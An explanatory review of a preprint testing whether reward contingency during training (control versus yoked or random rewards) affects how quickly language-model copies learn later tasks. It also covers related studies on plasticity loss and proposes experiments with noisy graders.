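Schulz added reference copies to find out whether having control had helped one copy or lacking it had harmed the other. The reference copies practised only the second game and did no reward learning. The table compares the result with the dogs' result.

| | With control | Yoked | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs: failures to escape, out of 10 | 2.63 | 7.25 | 2.25 |
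| Model copies: learning gain relative to reference copies | +3.81 | +0.56 | 0 |

The yoked dogs did much worse than dogs that had received no shocks, while the yoked copies learned about as fast as the reference copies. The copies with control did better than both other groups of copies. So the experiment found a benefit of control but didn't reproduce learned helplessness. Schulz notes that the proposed biological explanation depends on a stress response, which the model doesn't have.

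The benefit might have come from practising one answer consistently. To test this, Schulz used supervised learning to train another set of copies to reproduce the answers that the copies with control had given. These copies received no rewards for individual plays, yet they gained 3.35 points over the reference copies, close to the 3.81 points gained by the copies with control.

The rewards can't have affected the copies with control very often. The update compares each play's reward, minus its cost, with the average for the other seven plays. If all eight plays have the same answer, their effects on that answer cancel out. These copies gave an answer other than BA in only 57 plays, so at least 455 of their 512 updates contained only BA, and the rewards in those updates had no effect. That leaves an average of at most about seven updates per copy in which the rewards could have had an effect.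 If the copies in the comparison with reference copies behaved similarly, very few such updates were enough to produce the benefit.

### The same answers with different rewards

In Schulz's second experiment, both copies of a pair trained on the same answers, generated beforehand by Schulz. Each update had eight plays, two of them with the answer BA, and exactly two rewards. One copy always received its rewards for the two BA plays (a ΔP of 1), while the other received them for two plays chosen at random. No answer carried a penalty.

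The new task was less similar this time. It required three answers in a row from three options, used a new prompt format, and was taught through supervised training. Over the first eight updates, the copies whose rewards had depended on their answers gained 8.67 more points of probability than their twins. They learned faster in all 16 pairs.

This result is stronger evidence than the first experiment because neither the practised answers nor the number of rewards can explain the difference. But the copies with contingent rewards began the new task 2.92 points ahead, and a higher start can itself speed up learning. In the simple softmax learner described earlier, a supervised update raises a probability p by an amount roughly proportional to p(1 − p)², so a copy that starts at .07 would at first improve about 1.6 times as fast as one that starts at .04. Schulz acknowledges that the second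 experiment can't separate this effect from a change in plasticity.

The second experiment also had no reference copies. All the pairs came from one starting model that already preferred BA, so random rewards may have disrupted a useful rule while contingent rewards preserved it. Some of the 8.67-point gap could therefore come from random rewards harming one copy rather than contingent rewards helping the other.

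### Where the advantage was stored

Schulz looked in the weights for the source of the first experiment's advantage. When a network's weights change slightly, its outputs change roughly in proportion. The Jacobian is the matrix of how much each output changes with each weight.

Suppose two copies both give the correct answer with probability .5, so they would score the same on a test. If the same small weight change then raises θ, the number that sets this probability, by .1 in one copy and .2 in the other, their probabilities become .525 and .550.

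Schulz built a simplified stand-in for each copy from its starting answers and its Jacobian, then simulated training the stand-ins on the new task. Schulz saved the resulting predictions before training the copies themselves. The predicted advantages for the four targets ranged from 3.08 to 5.39 points, and the actual advantages ranged from 3.27 to 5.39.

When both twins' stand-ins used the starting model's Jacobian but kept their own starting answers, the predicted advantage almost vanished, ranging from −1.44 to 0.38 points. Swapping the twins' Jacobians reversed the advantage. So the advantage came almost entirely from how training moved the answers, rather than from the starting answers.

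This shows where the advantage is, but not how control produced it. The copies with control may simply have changed more with each update, as if they had a higher learning rate. Schulz standardized one aspect of the weights' scale to reduce such differences, but used only one learning rate in each test. Trying several rates would show whether the advantage remains when the twins each train at their own best rate.

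### Control or a consistent push

Rewards that depend on the answers also push the model consistently in one direction. In the second experiment, the advantage was 6/7 for each rewarded play and −2/7 for each unrewarded play. In the copy with contingent rewards, the two BA plays together contributed 12/7 to every update, or about 110 over 64 updates. With random rewards, the contributions from BA plays averaged zero, and their total over 64 updates would typically be about 5 in either direction.

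Consistent pushing alone might therefore explain the faster learning. The copies that practised the answers without rewards support this, because their training always used much the same answers. Schulz leaves the question open.

The yoked copies in the first experiment are some evidence against the simplest version of this idea. They learned to avoid the penalty by answering A first, but this consistent incentive didn't make them clearly faster learners than the reference copies. That may be because the penalty was small compared with the rewards, which arrived at random regardless of their answers.

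Adding two groups to the second experiment would help separate the effect of control from the effect of a consistent push. One group of copies would train on the same answers with a consistent push towards BA but no rewards. The other would have a different rewarded sequence in each update, so that rewards always depended on the answers but the pushes cancelled out over time. The second group should learn the new task faster than copies with random rewards if control itself matters, and the first group should do so if consistency matters.

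Better exploration can't explain the results, because a copy gained nothing from trying different actions in either new task. The first experiment's new task calculated the expected reward from exact probabilities, and the second's supplied the correct answers. The results also don't show that the copies represented having had control. Different updates left the copies with different weights, and one set of weights happened to make learning faster.

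Both models were small, and in the 0.6B model only 37.7 million parameters in the last four layers could change. The tasks were artificial, and the model had already learned the rewarded rule. The paper is a single-author preprint that apparently has no independent replication. Related evidence is also scarce. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, which Schulz co-wrote, found no study of language models in psychiatric terms that had produced a state through the consequences of the model's own actions. Ostrovski and colleagues didn't test how well their passive agents learned later tasks.

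### When more training makes learning slower

Most research on plasticity is about how long training lasts and what data it uses, rather than whether rewards depend on answers. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn. After each full cycle of 40 billion tokens, they trained a temporary copy on Vietnamese, which wasn't one of the eight, and measured how quickly it learned.

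Learning other languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model learned it less efficiently. This decline began right after the first cycle in the two smallest models and only after the seventh in the 83-million-parameter model. Larger models declined later, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. The researchers also found a loss of plasticity when the mixture of languages stayed the same throughout training.

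Schulz's copies trained for only 64 short updates on the first game, which may have been too few for this long-term decline to appear. Networks lose the most plasticity when the relationship between inputs and targets keeps changing, which is similar to what happens when rewards are random. Much longer training might therefore harm yoked copies, even though 64 updates did little damage.

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary post-training can also reduce a model's plasticity without lowering its score. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics examples for 2 or 32 passes through the data. The two versions scored 15.2% and 15.8% on MATH-500, but the version trained for 32 passes improved much less from reinforcement learning afterwards. Its weights changed less even though its gradients were larger.

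Measuring the average entropy of the model's next-token choices could have revealed the problem, because entropy fell from .184 after 2 passes to .024 after 32. Moving the weights partway back towards the original model and resetting the neurons most responsible for overconfidence restored much of the later improvement.

Supervised training also pushes a model consistently towards fixed answers, so these results suggest that consistent pushing helps later learning only up to a point, if at all. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that RLVR, which rewards a model using a reliable checker, can reduce the number of problems the model can solve, because sampling mostly reinforces success on problems it could already solve. The study did not measure how fast the model learned to solve new problems.

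### Whether noisy graders slow later learning

Schulz predicts that the less closely rewards follow a model's answers, the less the training will speed up later learning. If so, a model trained with a noisy grader would learn less from that training and learn more slowly the next time someone trained it. Schulz compared only perfectly contingent and completely random rewards in the second experiment, so the levels of contingency between them remain untested.

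Schulz proposes reassigning rewards at random for a growing share of the questions in a real post-training run. Researchers could shuffle the rewards among the answers to the same question. Each question would keep the same number of rewards and, with GRPO, the same set of advantages. If the checker is otherwise perfect and the questions are equally difficult, shuffling the rewards for 30% of the questions reduces the pooled ΔP from 1 to .7.

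The copies would need to train on answers collected beforehand, because otherwise the ones with better rewards would soon produce better answers. Separate runs could let the copies write their own answers, to test whether the effect persists under normal conditions. A reference group without reward training would show whether noisy rewards reduce a benefit or cause harm.

A copy trained on noisy rewards will probably end up knowing less mathematics, which alone could slow its progress on related problems. The later tasks should therefore include some that have little to do with mathematics. Researchers could also train the copies with noisy rewards until their accuracy matched the others', though the extra training might affect plasticity too. Comparing results from copies matched for accuracy with results from copies matched for number of updates would help separate these effects.

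If the advantage shrinks in proportion to ΔP, a ΔP of .7 would reduce Schulz's 8.67-point advantage by about 2.6 points. Results in that experiment varied so little between pairs that about six pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting this loss in the same game. A real post-training run would probably need many more pairs because its results vary far more between copies.
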